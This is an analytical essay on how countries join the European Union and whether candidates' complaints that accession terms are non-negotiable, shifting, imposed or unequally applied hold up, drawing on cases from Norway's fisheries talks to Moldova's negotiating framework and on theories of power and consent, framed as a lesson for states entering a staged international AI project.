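# Candidates' charges that EU membership conditions are one-sided and imposed, and what they suggest about a rival power's entry to a joint AI project

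## How a country joins the EU, and what candidates object to

The European Union (EU) is a group of 27 European countries with a single market, common institutions and a large body of shared law. Six countries founded it in the 1950s, and it has since enlarged seven times, most recently in 2013, when Croatia joined. To join, a country must adopt the EU's existing law, show that it can apply that law, and obtain the agreement of every current member. At each step the EU gives a benefit only if the country has met set conditions, a practice that scholars call conditionality.

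Ten countries are now at some stage of joining the EU, and many of their governments resent the process. They say the EU writes the terms, changes them along the way and judges some applicants more harshly than others. Their complaints matter beyond Europe because policy writers have proposed joint projects to build advanced AI that countries would enter in stages, gaining access and rights as they met more conditions. A rival power might one day have to decide whether to enter such a project on terms it did not write.

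### From application to treaty

Article 49 of the Treaty on European Union, reprinted in full in the law textbook chapter *The External Dimension of Joining and Leaving the EU*, sets out how a country joins. Any European state that respects the EU's values, such as democracy and the rule of law, may apply. The Council, made up of ministers from the member states, must act unanimously on the application after consulting the European Commission (the EU's executive) and obtaining the European Parliament's consent. The member states and the applicant then conclude a treaty, which each of them must ratify. No EU text defines "European", though the Council relied on the word when it turned down Morocco in 1987.

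In practice the procedure has many more steps. The Council first asks the Commission for an opinion on the applicant. According to the European Commission's *From EU Membership Application to Accession Negotiations* (2022), its officials send the country a questionnaire on every policy area of EU law, add information from other sources, and list the reforms it still has to make. The leaders of the member states then decide, again unanimously, whether to recognise the country as a candidate. Becoming a candidate does not start the negotiations. Serbia applied in December 2009, became a candidate in March 2012 and held its first round of negotiations in January 2014.

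The Commission checks candidates against the Copenhagen criteria, named after the summit where EU leaders agreed them in June 1993. A candidate needs stable institutions that guarantee democracy, the rule of law, human rights and the protection of minorities. It needs a functioning market economy that can cope with competition inside the EU. It must also be able to take on the obligations of membership, and a summit in Madrid in 1995 added the expectation that its administration be fit to carry them out. The Copenhagen text also mentions the EU's own capacity to absorb new members, a condition that a candidate can do nothing to meet. Under the Treaty of Rome of 1957, an applicant only had to be a European state. Nikolova (2006), in *Negotiating for EU Membership?*, a study of Bulgaria and Romania, points out that in 1993 the EU explicitly tied membership to criteria outside its treaties for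 the first time. She adds that the wording is vague enough to leave much to the judgement of whoever applies it.

Most of the work lies in the obligations of membership. The acquis (French for "that which has been agreed") is the whole body of EU law and obligations that a new member must accept: the treaties, legislation, rulings of the Court of Justice, foreign-policy decisions and international agreements. The European Commission's *Understanding Enlargement* (2011), a brochure for the public, put the rules at some 100,000 pages, and the EU keeps adding to them. For the talks it divides the acquis into 33 negotiating chapters, one for each policy area, such as fisheries, taxation or public procurement, and sorts these into six clusters. (Older counts of 35 include a chapter on institutions and one for leftover issues.)

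The European Commission's *Steps towards joining* describes the routine for each chapter. In a step called screening, Commission officials and the country's government check how far its laws already match the acquis. If the gap is large, the EU can set an opening benchmark, a specific result the country has to show before talks on the chapter begin. The candidate and the EU then each submit a position, and for most chapters the EU's position contains closing benchmarks. The chapter closes when every member government is satisfied that the candidate has met them, but only provisionally, under the principle that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed". The two chapters on courts, fundamental rights, justice and security also carry interim benchmarks, and no chapter can close until the candidate has met those.

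The Commission publishes a report on each country every year, and the Council uses it to decide the next steps. Commission staff draw on information from the EU's delegations in the countries, the member states, the European Parliament, non-governmental organisations and the candidates' own governments, but the Commission makes the final judgement. The reports of 4 November 2026 describe countries at very different stages. Montenegro has opened all 33 chapters and provisionally closed 21, and it could sign a treaty in June 2027, according to Babel's *The European Commission published a report on EU enlargement* (2026). Turkey's talks have been stalled since 2018. The Commission calls Georgia "a candidate country in name only", according to The Brussels Times' *EU candidates accelerate, but stark contrasts persist in accession progress*.

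After the last chapter closes, the two sides write the results into an accession treaty. The treaty includes any transition periods, which delay the full application of a rule for a limited time after accession, and any safeguard clauses, which let the EU restrict a new member's rights if that member fails to meet its obligations. Between signing the treaty and joining, the country may speak in EU bodies but not vote, so it casts its first vote on EU law only after accepting everything the existing members have already decided.

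### Where one government can stop the process

Joining the EU requires unanimous agreement from member states at far more stages than Article 49 indicates. CEP's *Reining in the Enlargement Vetoes* (2025), from a think tank in Belgrade, lists them: candidate status, the opening of talks, the framework for them, the opening of clusters, the setting and assessment of benchmarks, and the closing of each chapter. Even without the benchmarks, these decisions and the one to sign the treaty total 43: three at the start, six for clusters, 33 for chapters and one for the treaty. Ministers can take several of these decisions at one meeting, but any government can block any of them. Every member state must then ratify the treaty, by a vote in parliament or a referendum.

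The law required unanimity only for the main decisions on accession, according to the Institut für Europäische Politik's *A Europe that acts* (2026). After the 2004 enlargement, the member states extended it in practice to technical steps, well beyond what the negotiating frameworks had foreseen.

An EU member government can block a candidate for reasons that have little to do with the Copenhagen criteria. The Council approved talks with North Macedonia in March 2020, but they did not formally open until July 2022, mainly because of a dispute with Bulgaria over identity, language and history. The European Parliament's *The Enlargement of the Union* describes this case and Turkey's. Eight of Turkey's negotiating chapters remain blocked over Cyprus, and individual member states have opposed opening others. *Unblocking the EU accession process for Ukraine*, published by the Ukrainian think tank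 New Europe Center in December 2025, made the same complaint about Hungary, describing vetoes often unrelated to the candidate's merits. Ukraine had opened four clusters of chapters by November 2026, so such a blockage can end, but the candidate does not control when.

Some EU governments share the worry. In January 2024 Germany and Slovenia proposed that a qualified majority, a large majority short of unanimity, should be enough to open a cluster, according to Clingendael's *Unblocking decision making in EU enlargement*. That change would keep the vetoes at the start and end of the process, and the final veto may be the hardest to get past. Marine Le Pen, a candidate in France's 2027 presidential election, has said she would oppose any enlargement, according to the Romanian news report *Raportul Comisiei Europene privind extinderea* (Teodoreanu, 2026).

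### Four charges that are often run together

Candidates usually raise several objections together. Dnes.bg's *Мицкоски с ново послание за ЕС*, a Bulgarian news report, covers remarks in which Hristijan Mickoski, the prime minister of North Macedonia, did this. He said that his country meets the requirements and then faces artificial obstacles, that the demands never end, that it started the accession process before Croatia did, and that the previous government had in effect handed the EU a blank sheet of paper. These are separate claims, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

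The simplest charge is that the rules cannot be negotiated. By Nikolova's account, Bulgaria and Romania had little bargaining leeway and spent their talks mostly on the timetable for adopting existing EU law. Both scholars and candidate governments make this charge, and the Commission does not deny it. In its 2011 brochure, the Commission warned that the word "negotiation" can be misleading and said the rules are "not negotiable". It had already relied on this principle in its September 1967 opinion on the United Kingdom, Ireland, Denmark and Norway, according to CVCE, a research archive on European integration, so the principle was not invented later for poorer applicants. Candidates can obtain mostly extra time, through transition periods that the Jacques Delors Institute (2026) describes as common but strictly limited. Accession treaties and negotiating documents can test the charge fairly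 directly. It would fail if new members had regularly won lasting exemptions on important matters.

The claim that a candidate has no real choice is much stronger. In early 1999 Ivan Kostov, then Bulgaria's prime minister, attacked the EU's "diktat" over the closure of the Kozloduy nuclear power station, the country's main energy supplier. Later that year the Commission made the opening of negotiations depend on a timetable for decommissioning four of the plant's units. But what followed, in Nikolova's account, looks much like bargaining. Bulgaria's ambassador to the EU said in November that the closing date would depend on financial compensation, the Commission offered substantial aid for the energy sector, and the two sides reached a compromise at the last minute. However, she thinks it possible that Bulgaria and Romania would accept a less generous deal than earlier entrants because they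 feared that the EU would postpone or cancel their membership.

Candidates can refuse, as Georgia's government did in late November 2024, when it decided not to pursue the opening of talks and rejected EU financial support until 2028. The dispute is therefore over whether being able to refuse is enough to make acceptance free. Negotiating documents can't settle that without a theory of consent, which must include a standard for how bad a country's outside option (what it gets if it refuses) can be before its acceptance no longer counts as free. Economic and security data can then show how bad that option was in a given case. Some writers inside the EU have come close to charging that the conditions are one-sided and imposed. Macek (2023), in *Advocating gradual accession to the European Union*, called the relationship "highly asymmetrical" and likened it to that of teacher and pupil.

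Candidates also charge that the EU adds or tightens conditions after they have begun to meet them. North Macedonia changed its name to end a dispute with Greece, and then faced a demand for another constitutional amendment, to name Bulgarians among its peoples. "No one can promise that these will be the last amendments," Mickoski said, according to Fakti.bg's *Mickoski*. When he was in opposition, his party had also warned the government not to accept the condition. According to Fakti.bg's *EC*, a news report on the Commission's 2026 assessment, North Macedonia has been a candidate since December 2005, and the amendment entered the Council's conclusions in July 2022. The case is hard to judge because the demand was added long after the country became a candidate, but it is also a promise that the country gave and has not kept, which is how the Commission treats it.

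Testing this charge therefore requires comparing conditions over time from a stated starting date. The comparison also has to separate new conditions from growth of the acquis, which binds existing members too, and from stricter enforcement of old conditions, though all three feel much the same to a candidate. An older commentary from Clingendael, a Dutch institute for international relations, found the complaints of Turkey and some Balkan countries "both right and wrong" on roughly these grounds. The organisation that first held out membership to Turkey was a much looser economic union, so the terms did change over the decades. But the commentator attributed part of the later strictness to closer policing of existing rules, after Bulgaria and Romania had joined with reforms that turned out to be largely for show.

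The remaining charge is that the EU applies a double standard, judging the same conduct differently depending on the country. Turkey's government is the best-known source of this charge, and the Clingendael commentary describes Ankara as accusing Brussels of finding new arguments each time to keep Turkey out. Nikolova records a similar worry about Bulgaria and Romania, which had to pass a supplementary report on their economies before the substantial phase of their talks could start. The Council of the EU's official reply is that all candidates must satisfy the Copenhagen criteria. That is true, but it doesn't address the vetoes, which any government may use against one candidate and not another.

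The evidence here has to come from comparing countries, and good comparisons are hard to find. EU leaders made Bosnia and Herzegovina a candidate in December 2022 although it had failed to deliver on most of the 14 priorities the Commission had set, and in March 2024 they agreed to open talks without further preconditions. North Macedonia, whose foreign policy is fully aligned with the EU's, still cannot open its first cluster of negotiating chapters. The contrast is suggestive, but the countries differ in many other ways, and the leaders made their decisions on Bosnia after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had changed their view of the whole region. Turkey is even harder to match with another country. Individual member states were blocking its chapters years before the rule of law there deteriorated sharply in 2016, and since then its conduct alone might have been enough to stop the talks.

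## What candidates can negotiate: the evidence of treaties and negotiating documents

Article 49 leaves candidates more room to bargain than they get in practice. It makes the "conditions of admission" the subject of an agreement between the member states and the applicant, and its wording does not oblige the applicant to accept the whole acquis. That obligation comes from practice, which Hillion (2010), in *The Creeping Nationalisation of the EU Enlargement Policy*, traces back to the start of enlargement. Hillion also describes how EU leaders and the Commission then added further conditions piece by piece to a very short treaty text.

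The obligation is in each candidate's negotiating framework, which sets the ground rules for its talks. The Commission drafts the framework, the member states adopt it, and the candidate receives it at the first conference. The *Negotiating Framework* for Moldova (European Union, 2024) requires the country to apply the acquis as it stands on the day it joins, including every rule the members adopt during the talks. Moldova must also accept the outcome of any other accession talks that finish first, a duty the European Union (2005) had also placed on Turkey. According to European Pravda's *Kyiv will take the Albanian path to EU membership* (2024), a Ukrainian news analysis, the Commission copied most of Ukraine's draft framework from those of Albania and North Macedonia, and Moldova's draft differed from Ukraine's in one small point. The copying suggests that Ukraine's government had little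 influence on the text, but it also means that these candidates started on nearly the same terms.

Candidates can negotiate only a fairly narrow range of matters. According to the law textbook *The External Dimension of Joining and Leaving the EU*, the two sides settle only how and when the candidate will adopt EU rules, so these are not negotiations in the usual sense of talks between equal sovereign states. The Croatian Foreign Ministry's *Negotiations on Accession* similarly describes the subject of Croatia's talks as the conditions under which the country will adopt and apply the acquis, including any transition periods it asks for.

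Moldova's framework allows two kinds of adjustment. "Specific adaptations" fit an existing rule to a new member, for instance by adding its national authorities to a list, and must follow the principles already in the acquis. Transitional measures delay a rule's application to the new member. Neither may change EU rules or policies for the other members.

### One chapter from start to finish

Chapter 11, on agriculture and rural development, is a useful example because farm policy has caused trouble in most enlargements. In Moldova's framework, the chapter belongs to a cluster with food safety, fisheries, regional policy and the budget.

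After screening, Moldova may face opening benchmarks for the whole cluster, so a shortfall in food safety or fisheries can hold up the talks on farming. Moldova can't propose a different farm policy in its position on the chapter, but it can ask for time. Any request must be limited in time and scope and come with a plan for applying the rule in stages. In areas linked to the single market, transition periods should be "short and few". The EU will consider longer ones where adapting is very expensive, if Moldova has a detailed, budgeted plan.

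The EU answers with a common position, which the Commission drafts and all the member governments must agree. Its closing benchmarks usually require a candidate both to match its laws to the EU's and to show a record of applying them. Moldova also has to show that it is carrying out anti-corruption policies in the field. The EU can write restrictions for its own benefit into the same document. Under the framework, transitional measures may serve the Union's interest as well as Moldova's, and the areas listed as likely to need transition periods, derogations (exemptions from a rule) or safeguard clauses are agriculture, structural policies and the free movement of workers.

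All 27 governments must agree to close a chapter provisionally, and Moldova must still report on it regularly afterwards. If the country stops meeting important benchmarks, the Commission can recommend reopening the chapter, and the Council must hear Moldova's case. The reopening then takes effect unless a qualified majority of member states rejects it within 90 days, so no government has to vote for it.

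The meetings themselves offer little chance to change any of this. Avery (1995), who was a director in the Commission's enlargement task force, describes the 1993–94 talks with Austria, Sweden, Finland and Norway in *The Commission's Perspective on the EFTA Accession Negotiations*. The four countries were then members of the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), a looser trading group. Until the last days, he writes, each side read out prepared speeches, and the country speaking for the Union could say only what the members had agreed in advance. A counter-proposal from the candidate therefore meant reopening a deal among the members. He thought applicants could get the impression that they had "accidentally intruded" into a negotiation inside the Union.

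### Fishing rights, 1970 to 1972

The six founding members had no common fisheries policy when they opened talks with Britain, Ireland, Denmark and Norway in Luxembourg on 30 June 1970. They agreed to establish one later that day, according to *Attacking the Sacred Cow*, Allers's account based on government archives. Three of the four applicants were among the world's largest fishing nations, and all four had lobbied the Six beforehand.

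The equal access rule hurt most. Article 2 of the regulation that followed in October obliged each member to give the other members' fishing vessels equal access to its waters, as worded in *The Common Fisheries Policy Part 1*, a page by the British campaign group CIBUK. Norway had reserved the 12 nautical miles (about 22 kilometres) off its coast for its own fishermen since the 1960s, and as a member it would have had to open them.

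Norwegian diplomats had reported since 1966 that a common fisheries policy was coming, and Jean-François Deniau, the commissioner for enlargement, described it to them as the final piece of the common agricultural policy, the shared system of farm support. But Allers concludes that the Six chose the timing deliberately, because they wanted to face the applicants with a policy already in place. Germany's agriculture minister, Josef Ertl, told the others they should consider Norway's interests as a fishing nation, and several of them objected. In September Germany suggested considering a role for the applicants in shaping the policy. Maurice Schumann, the French foreign minister, refused anything that would let them take part in the members' deliberations.

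These events support the candidates' complaint about as well as any single episode could, but what followed supports it less. By mid-1971, according to the British government's *The Outcome of the Negotiations*, the two sides had dealt with every crucial issue except fisheries. In November Britain, Ireland and Denmark accepted a compromise. It let member states restrict fishing within six nautical miles of their coasts until 31 December 1982, according to CVCE's *Outcome of the negotiations with the applicant countries* (1972). Allers adds that the limit was 12 miles in certain coastal areas.

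Norway held out for more and obtained a 12-mile zone along almost the whole coast from the North Cape to Egersund, near the southern tip, as well as a special protocol in the accession treaty, though the zone was still limited to ten years. According to Allers, fisheries was the only field in the enlargement where the Six abandoned their opening position.

Britain's chief negotiator, Geoffrey Rippon, called his country's fishing deal a permanent exemption in practice, which Schumann denied. Rippon was closer to the truth. In 1983 the members, by then including Britain, Ireland and Denmark, let every member keep a coastal zone of up to 12 miles, and they have renewed the arrangement each decade since.

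Norway never joined. On 25 September 1972, 53.5% of its voters rejected the treaty (Emmert and Petrović, *The Past, Present, and Future of EU Enlargement*). It is hard to say how much fisheries contributed to the result. Allers reports that the decision of 30 June turned the fishing industry from fairly favourable to openly hostile, and gave sceptics proof that small states would have limited influence. CVCE's *Norway's refusal* treats fishing as the most sensitive issue in the talks. With a result that close, the industry's change of mind alone might have decided the vote.

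But farmers also opposed the treaty, and many Norwegians distrusted anything called a "union" so soon after independence and German occupation. The Labour government also gave its opponents a head start by withholding its recommendation until it knew the terms. Norwegians voted No again in 1994, by 52.2%, although the Union had not produced a new fisheries policy on the opening day of those talks. Norway might therefore have stayed out even without the Six's 1970 decision.

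### Farm payments after 2004

In 1970 the members made a new rule before the applicants could vote, whereas in the 2004 enlargement they delayed the benefits of an existing rule. The EU pays farmers an annual sum, known as a direct payment, from its common budget. When ten countries, eight of them formerly communist, joined on 1 May 2004, the accession treaty set the payments to their farmers at 25% of the level in the existing member states. The share rose to 30% in 2005, 35% in 2006 and 40% in 2007, and then by ten points a year to 100% in 2013.

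A farm in a new member state that would have received €10,000 a year at the full rate would have received €48,000 from the EU between 2004 and 2012, about 53% of the full €90,000. (This ignores changes in the full rate and the top-ups of up to 30 percentage points that the new members' governments could add, mostly at their own expense.) Meanwhile, the farm competed in a single market with farms in France or Germany that received the full rate.

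The reason was largely money, and Avery had foreseen the problem nine years earlier. He expected the cost of extending farm and regional policies to central and eastern Europe to be substantial, and listed three ways to deal with it. The Union could reform the policies first, apply a cheaper version to the newcomers, or grant transition periods long enough to revise the policies after enlargement. He called the cheaper version "second-class" membership and doubted it would last, since the newcomers would have votes.

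The 2004 terms combined second-class treatment with a transition period, because the lower rate of farm payments had a fixed end date. They formally complied with *Agenda 2000*, the Commission's plan for the eastern enlargement, which allowed "transition measures - but not derogations". The ten countries took on the obligations of EU farm policy at once but received its main financial benefit in stages over nine years. A candidate told that the acquis applies in full to everyone could reasonably ask why this part of it didn't apply in full to the new members.

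### What candidates won, and what members kept for themselves

Candidates have won more than the EU's opening statements suggest. In February 1993 the Council's president told the EFTA applicants to expect only technical adjustments and, in exceptional cases, temporary derogations. Avery calls that formula misleading because he thinks the Union adopts it partly as a tactic and the "technical" adjustments can go quite far. He was describing his own side's conduct, but the concessions he lists are specific.

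Some of these concessions were temporary. Austria, Sweden, Finland and Norway could keep environmental standards stricter than the EU's for four years, and Austria could keep limiting transit by heavy lorries for up to nine years. All four could keep their restrictions on foreigners buying second homes for five years.

Other concessions were financial. The Union created a new category of regional funding for northern areas of Sweden, Finland and Norway. It also agreed to four years of payments to ease the switch to lower EU farm prices, and Sweden received a share even though it had already switched before joining. In 1971, Norway had similarly kept direct subsidies for products such as milk by relabelling them as transport costs. Its agriculture minister, Thorstein Treholt, called this "permanent exemptions".

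The EU also refused many of the applicants' requests. It would not let Austria and Sweden phase in their budget contributions, and it insisted that farmers face EU prices from the first day of membership. The applicants' agriculture ministers had jointly opposed immediate price alignment, but each country negotiated separately, and once Finland gave way, Austria and then Norway had to follow. Even the four years for environmental standards were a step down, because the same countries already had an exemption with no end date under the European Economic Area, the agreement that lets some non-members into the single market.

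Some accession treaties contain exceptions with no end date. Sweden may still sell snus, a type of oral tobacco that EU law bans elsewhere. A protocol to Finland's treaty lets the Åland Islands restrict who may buy land there, and one to Malta's lets it limit purchases of second homes. These exceptions matter locally, but none affects how a major EU policy works. The most relevant evidence on the charge that the rules are not negotiable is that new members have not regularly won lasting exemptions on important matters. The main qualification is that a "temporary" measure, such as the coastal fishing zones, can become a lasting one.

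Existing members have also obtained transition periods that restrict newcomers. The free movement of workers is one of the basic freedoms of the single market, but the treaties of 2003 let existing members restrict it for up to seven years for people from the eight formerly communist entrants. Grabbe records in *The EU's Transformative Power* that 12 of the 15 decided in 2004 to do so. According to Avery, members had also wanted protection from cheaper labour, industrial goods and farm produce when Spain and Portugal were negotiating.

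The two sets of concessions look similar in length. Those for the EFTA applicants lasted four to nine years, while the restrictions on workers lasted seven and the reduced farm payments nine. Some of the 2004 entrants also won long transition periods, including Poland, which could restrict foreign purchases of farmland for 12 years.

Candidates mostly won time to keep a national rule or subsidy, while members delayed access to jobs in the richer countries and to farm support, the two things that many people in poorer countries most wanted from joining.

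The EFTA applicants' wealth seems to explain part of this, because they threatened no important industry inside the Union. Bargaining position may also matter. In 1993 the Union's fisheries experts wanted to phase out tariffs on Norwegian fish slowly. Others dropped the idea, partly because it would have given Norway a strong argument for delaying its own obligations on catches and access to waters. The risk of similar demands in return evidently didn't deter 12 governments in 2004.

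### The EU's defence of a non-negotiable acquis

The EU's case begins with the applicant's request to join. Avery writes that an applicant requests membership because it expects to benefit, so it should not expect the mutual concessions of an ordinary treaty between two parties. Whether that request makes the terms freely chosen is a separate question. The EU's case rests mainly on two further arguments.

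One reason members refuse to renegotiate the rules with each entrant is that a common legal order would not survive it. The rules are a set of bargains in which members accepted one policy in return for another. Italy's foreign minister, Amintore Fanfani, said in 1967 that no amount of goodwill would lead the members to accept measures that could destroy what they had built over years. Farm policy was part of the founding bargain, and a permanent exemption for Norway, even with its small farm sector, would have encouraged applicants and members to ask for the same. In a single market, a country that keeps its own rules can also undercut the others.

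The other argument is that a new member gets a vote, and so takes part in every later decision on equal terms with those who wrote the earlier ones. Avery reports a remark that accession talks are really about obtaining "a 'microphone and a name-plate'", meaning a seat in the Council, from which the new member can pursue its interests like any other. Norwegian legal experts reasoned similarly in 1967, when they judged that associate status, the alternative to membership, would be undemocratic because it would bind Norway to most Community policies without giving it any influence over them.

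Good evidence supports the Union's fear that a concession to one candidate will lead others to demand the same. In the EFTA talks, Austria accepted a three-year transition for its environmental standards, then obtained four years after Sweden did. The Union resisted phasing in Sweden's budget contribution partly because Austria and Norway would have wanted the same, and even Germany was debating its own payments. In early 1972, British and Irish negotiators threatened to reconsider their fishing agreement if Norway's was too generous. When a dozen or more countries are negotiating, one exemption can lead others to reopen several settled chapters.

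The EU can still grant lasting exemptions. An accession treaty has the same rank as the EU's founding treaties, so the members can write an exception into it if they all agree, as they did for Malta and Sweden. Existing members also have standing exemptions from large parts of the acquis. Denmark has a treaty right to stay out of the euro, and Ireland remains outside the Schengen area, where countries have abolished checks at their shared borders, whereas Moldova has to commit to joining both the euro and Schengen.

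Denmark and Ireland could obtain their exemptions because they were already members, with a veto, when the others wrote those rules into the treaties. Candidates' complaints about unequal power have some force, since EU law evidently allows exceptions for countries that were members when the rules were written.

The need for a common order also does not justify everything that members add to it during the talks. The Dutch government argued in 1970 that the Six could not stand still on fisheries merely because others had applied, and that they could discuss the matter with the applicants later. This is sound as a general principle, because accession talks can last more than a decade and a freeze would give applicants a veto before they had joined. But it is a much weaker defence of what the Six did on 30 June, when they completed an outline policy on the opening day of talks with countries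 whose waters it would affect most. The policy was only a few hours old, so reopening it would have disrupted members less than reopening a rule they had relied on for years.

The argument about the vote works well when a new member joins before a decision falls due. The best example is coastal fishing zones, where Britain, Ireland and Denmark accepted a ten-year limit and were voting members when it expired. But a vote is more useful for blocking a change than for making one. If the existing rule returns automatically when a transition period ends, the new member needs a majority, or sometimes unanimity, to keep its exception.

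In 1994 Austria's negotiators preferred a default in their favour to the promise of a vote. The limits they negotiated on lorries were to last nine years, in three stages of three years. On the last day, the talks nearly broke down over who would have to act before the final stage could begin. The Union wanted a qualified majority to approve it, but Austria, which would by then have been a member for six years, did not want to depend on the others' votes. Under the compromise, a scientific study would determine whether pollution from lorries had fallen by 60%. If it had not, the limits would continue automatically unless a qualified majority adopted equivalent protection.

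A new member also gets its vote late, and possibly with conditions. Before it joins, Moldova must gradually align its foreign policy with the EU's, and it may adopt EU rules early in exchange for partial market access, with no vote on the policy or the rules. After it joins, border controls with other members will end only after a separate Council decision. The framework also calls for "clear commitments" that no future member will be able to "unduly block" other candidates, which would limit a veto that existing members have used freely. The safeguards proposed in 2026 for the years after accession could restrict a newcomer's rights further.

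The countries that joined the EU in 2004 had a vote in the Council from the first day of membership, but this changed little for their farmers, whose direct payments still rose by the steps set in the accession treaty until 2013.

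## Can terms be imposed on a country that chooses to join? Theories of power and consent

Ten countries signed the 2003 accession treaty, which included reduced farm payments, and voters in nine approved it in referendums, according to Grabbe's chronology. Anyone who calls those terms imposed has to explain how they could be imposed on countries that voted for them. Scholars have offered several explanations, and they disagree mainly about where the EU's power over an applicant comes from.

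### The side that needs the deal less

The political scientists Moravcsik and Vachudova (2003), in *National Interests, State Power, and EU Enlargement*, explain the terms without assuming ill will. In their account, the country that gains most from an agreement, compared with carrying on alone, wants it most and so gives up most to get it. They call this "asymmetrical interdependence", meaning that each side depends on the other but one depends more.

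In the eastern enlargement, the ten applicants next in line had a combined output of 3 to 5% of that of the 15 existing members, about the same ratio as Mexico's to that of the United States. One forecast that Moravcsik and Vachudova cite put the long-term gain at €23–50 billion for the new members and about €10 billion for the old ones. Relative to the size of their economies, the new members stood to gain more than 40 times as much as the old ones, even on the most conservative of these figures.

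The same pattern appeared among the founders in the 1950s. The Netherlands had proposed the customs union and gained most from it per head, and it made the largest concessions in the Treaty of Rome. Dutch politicians and voters attacked the treaty bitterly, although there was never a realistic chance that the country would reject it. France, which might well have rejected it, obtained almost everything it wanted. On this view, candidates feel they bargained badly precisely because they have so much to gain.

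This account fits the financial terms well. Moravcsik and Vachudova concede that some of the terms offered to the eastern applicants served the members' narrow interests, including a cap on EU spending in the new member states at 4% of their GDP. EU structural funds (money for poorer regions) had been worth 8% of GDP to Portugal at their peak. The account also fits the fishing talks of 1970–72, in which Norway, the applicant most willing to refuse, won the best terms.

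The argument from need fits the acquis less well. If need decided everything, a rich applicant with little need of the EU would get lighter rules, yet Moravcsik and Vachudova themselves describe the requirements as "uniformly applied". Need explains why candidates accept the acquis, but the members' fear of setting precedents better explains why they won't make exceptions for anyone.

Another political scientist, Frank Schimmelfennig, doubted that interests explained the enlargement at all. He argued that the members' own rhetoric had committed them to admitting countries that shared their liberal values, although a looser association would have served the members' interests better. If he is right, the weaker side won the most important point, membership itself, by appealing to principle. Moravcsik and Vachudova reply that it was easy for the members to act on principle because enlargement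 cost them little.

Their claim that entrants gained on balance is the easiest to check. They could imagine a new member losing outright only if its farmers received no effective subsidy and also couldn't compete with subsidised western produce. That didn't quite happen, since farmers received reduced payments from the start. Two decades later, according to Review of Democracy's *On Exceeded Expectations and Lost Illusions* (2024), Poland and Slovenia had clearly done better in recent years than Greece or Italy, though the EU's eastern peripheries had not disappeared. Comparisons like this can't isolate the effect of membership, but they make it hard to argue that joining condemned the east to fall behind.

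### Empire, hegemony and the "standard of civilisation"

A second group of scholars asks why the applicants needed the EU so much. The sociologist József Böröcz edited the best-known collection of this work, Böröcz, Kovács and colleagues (2001), *Empire's New Clothes*. Obad (2008), *The European Union from the Postcolonial Perspective*, summarises his argument. Nine of the 15 member states had controlled almost half of the world's surface outside Europe and Antarctica less than a century earlier, and the wealth and central position that they owed partly to their colonies now attract the eastern applicants. Almost all candidates privatised state assets and offered tax breaks to foreign investors, and companies based in the EU became the largest investors in the region. Böröcz does not conclude that the EU is necessarily evil. Böröcz (2001), *Bevezető*, argues that overseas empire survives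 mainly as a memory, while empire over neighbouring lands is directly visible in enlargement.

Other writers in this tradition describe hegemony, domination that lasts because the weaker side has come to share the stronger side's idea of what is normal. Obad cites the Bulgarian cultural historian Alexander Kiossev, who called some European cultures "self-colonising" because they adopted western models admiringly and uncritically. Melinda Kovács and Peter Kabachnik, who contributed to Böröcz's project, wrote of an "illusion of self-determination" that lets applicants regard the application as their own decision.

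The Polish political scientist Jan Zielonka makes a milder version of the argument. Applicants had to adopt more than 20,000 laws and regulations, and the EU sent officials to monitor them. Their compliance, he wrote, was "voluntary only in theory", because they had too much to lose by refusing the EU's demands. His Wilson Center summary of his book, *Europe as Empire*, describes the policy as "truly imperial", a way to assert control over unstable and poor neighbours. But he considers the empire benign. It works through privileges rather than war, and the countries it absorbs become members. In fields such as public administration they can choose among several models, and the EU's checks are somewhat superficial and inconsistent.

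A third variant compares EU conditions with the "standard of civilisation". In the 19th century, European powers accepted other states as full members of international society only if they met requirements that resemble the Copenhagen criteria. These included a working bureaucracy, proper courts, respect for international law, and basic rights, especially for foreigners. Hartmut Behr found three features common to both practices: Europeans set the standards on their own authority, they offer different countries different terms and speeds, and they picture a developed core surrounded by less developed zones. Cebeci (2019), in *Deconstructing the EU's "Standards of Civilisation"*, traces all three in statements about Turkey by European politicians and officials.

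Most of this work rests on interpreting texts. The papers in *Empire's New Clothes* mainly analyse EU documents, politicians' speeches and the programme of an Austrian far-right party. Cebeci examined over 90 public statements made between 1999 and 2015, and acknowledges that she selected examples that matched Behr's three features. This method can show that European officials sometimes talk down to candidates, but not how often they do so or whether that attitude changed a single condition. Comparing the statements about Turkey with statements about Austria or Norway would have been a stronger test of the claim.

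Britain's entry also counts against a purely colonial explanation of one-sided terms. Britain had ruled the largest colonial empire, yet it had to accept the same non-negotiable rules as Bulgaria did later, and Moravcsik and Vachudova call its terms of entry strikingly unfavourable. A colonial attitude might still help to explain the close inspection of courts, administration and minority rights, which came with the 1993 criteria and fell mainly on countries further east.

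It is also unclear how much control the EU had. Grabbe concludes that it had the potential for enormous influence over policy in the eastern candidates but did not fulfil that potential, because its criteria were imprecise and inconsistent. From May 1992, for instance, the EU's association agreements with these countries included a clause that let it suspend an agreement if the partner abandoned the rule of law or free elections. The EU publicly criticised undemocratic practices in Slovakia in 1994 and 1995 but did not use the clause.

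Whether the EU is an empire depends largely on what the word means. The German Marshall Fund's *What Happened to the European Union?* rejects the comparison because the EU has no army or single leader and doesn't spread one culture outwards from a capital. Slobodian's *The delusion of a new European empire* (2023) discusses the historian Timothy Garton Ash's proposal for a "more imperial" EU, by which he meant, among other things, one that takes fewer decisions unanimously. If an empire is simply a hierarchy with a strong centre, countries can join one by consent, so calling the EU an empire doesn't establish whether its members consented.

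### Compliance on the surface

The French philosopher Michel Foucault used the term "governmentality" for power that works by shaping how people govern themselves. Cebeci (2016), in *De-Europeanisation or Counter-Conduct?*, applies the idea to Turkey, arguing that the EU's benchmarks, classifications and annual reports train a candidate to regulate itself by EU standards. Foucault also thought that such power always meets "counter-conduct", a wish to be governed differently that usually takes subtle forms and stays inside the system. A candidate can therefore accept the conditions outwardly and resist them from within.

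Turkey's judicial reform is the most instructive of her examples. In September 2010 Turkey amended its constitution to change the composition of the council that oversees judges and prosecutors. The opposition objected that this would make the courts less impartial. The Commission's 2011 report noted that the new laws addressed several of its priorities and earlier criticisms, and it mentioned the opposition's legal challenge only in a footnote that left out the reasons. A government could thus get credit from the Commission for a reform that its opponents thought would weaken the rule of law. Turkey also resisted more openly by publishing progress reports on itself in 2012 and 2013, the same type of document that the Commission uses to judge candidates.

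In this account, unlike the empire accounts, the weaker side has some power. The Commission has to work mainly through the candidate's government, and Cebeci argues that the process strengthens that government at home. A Turkish minister could therefore gain from the terms while complaining that they were imposed.

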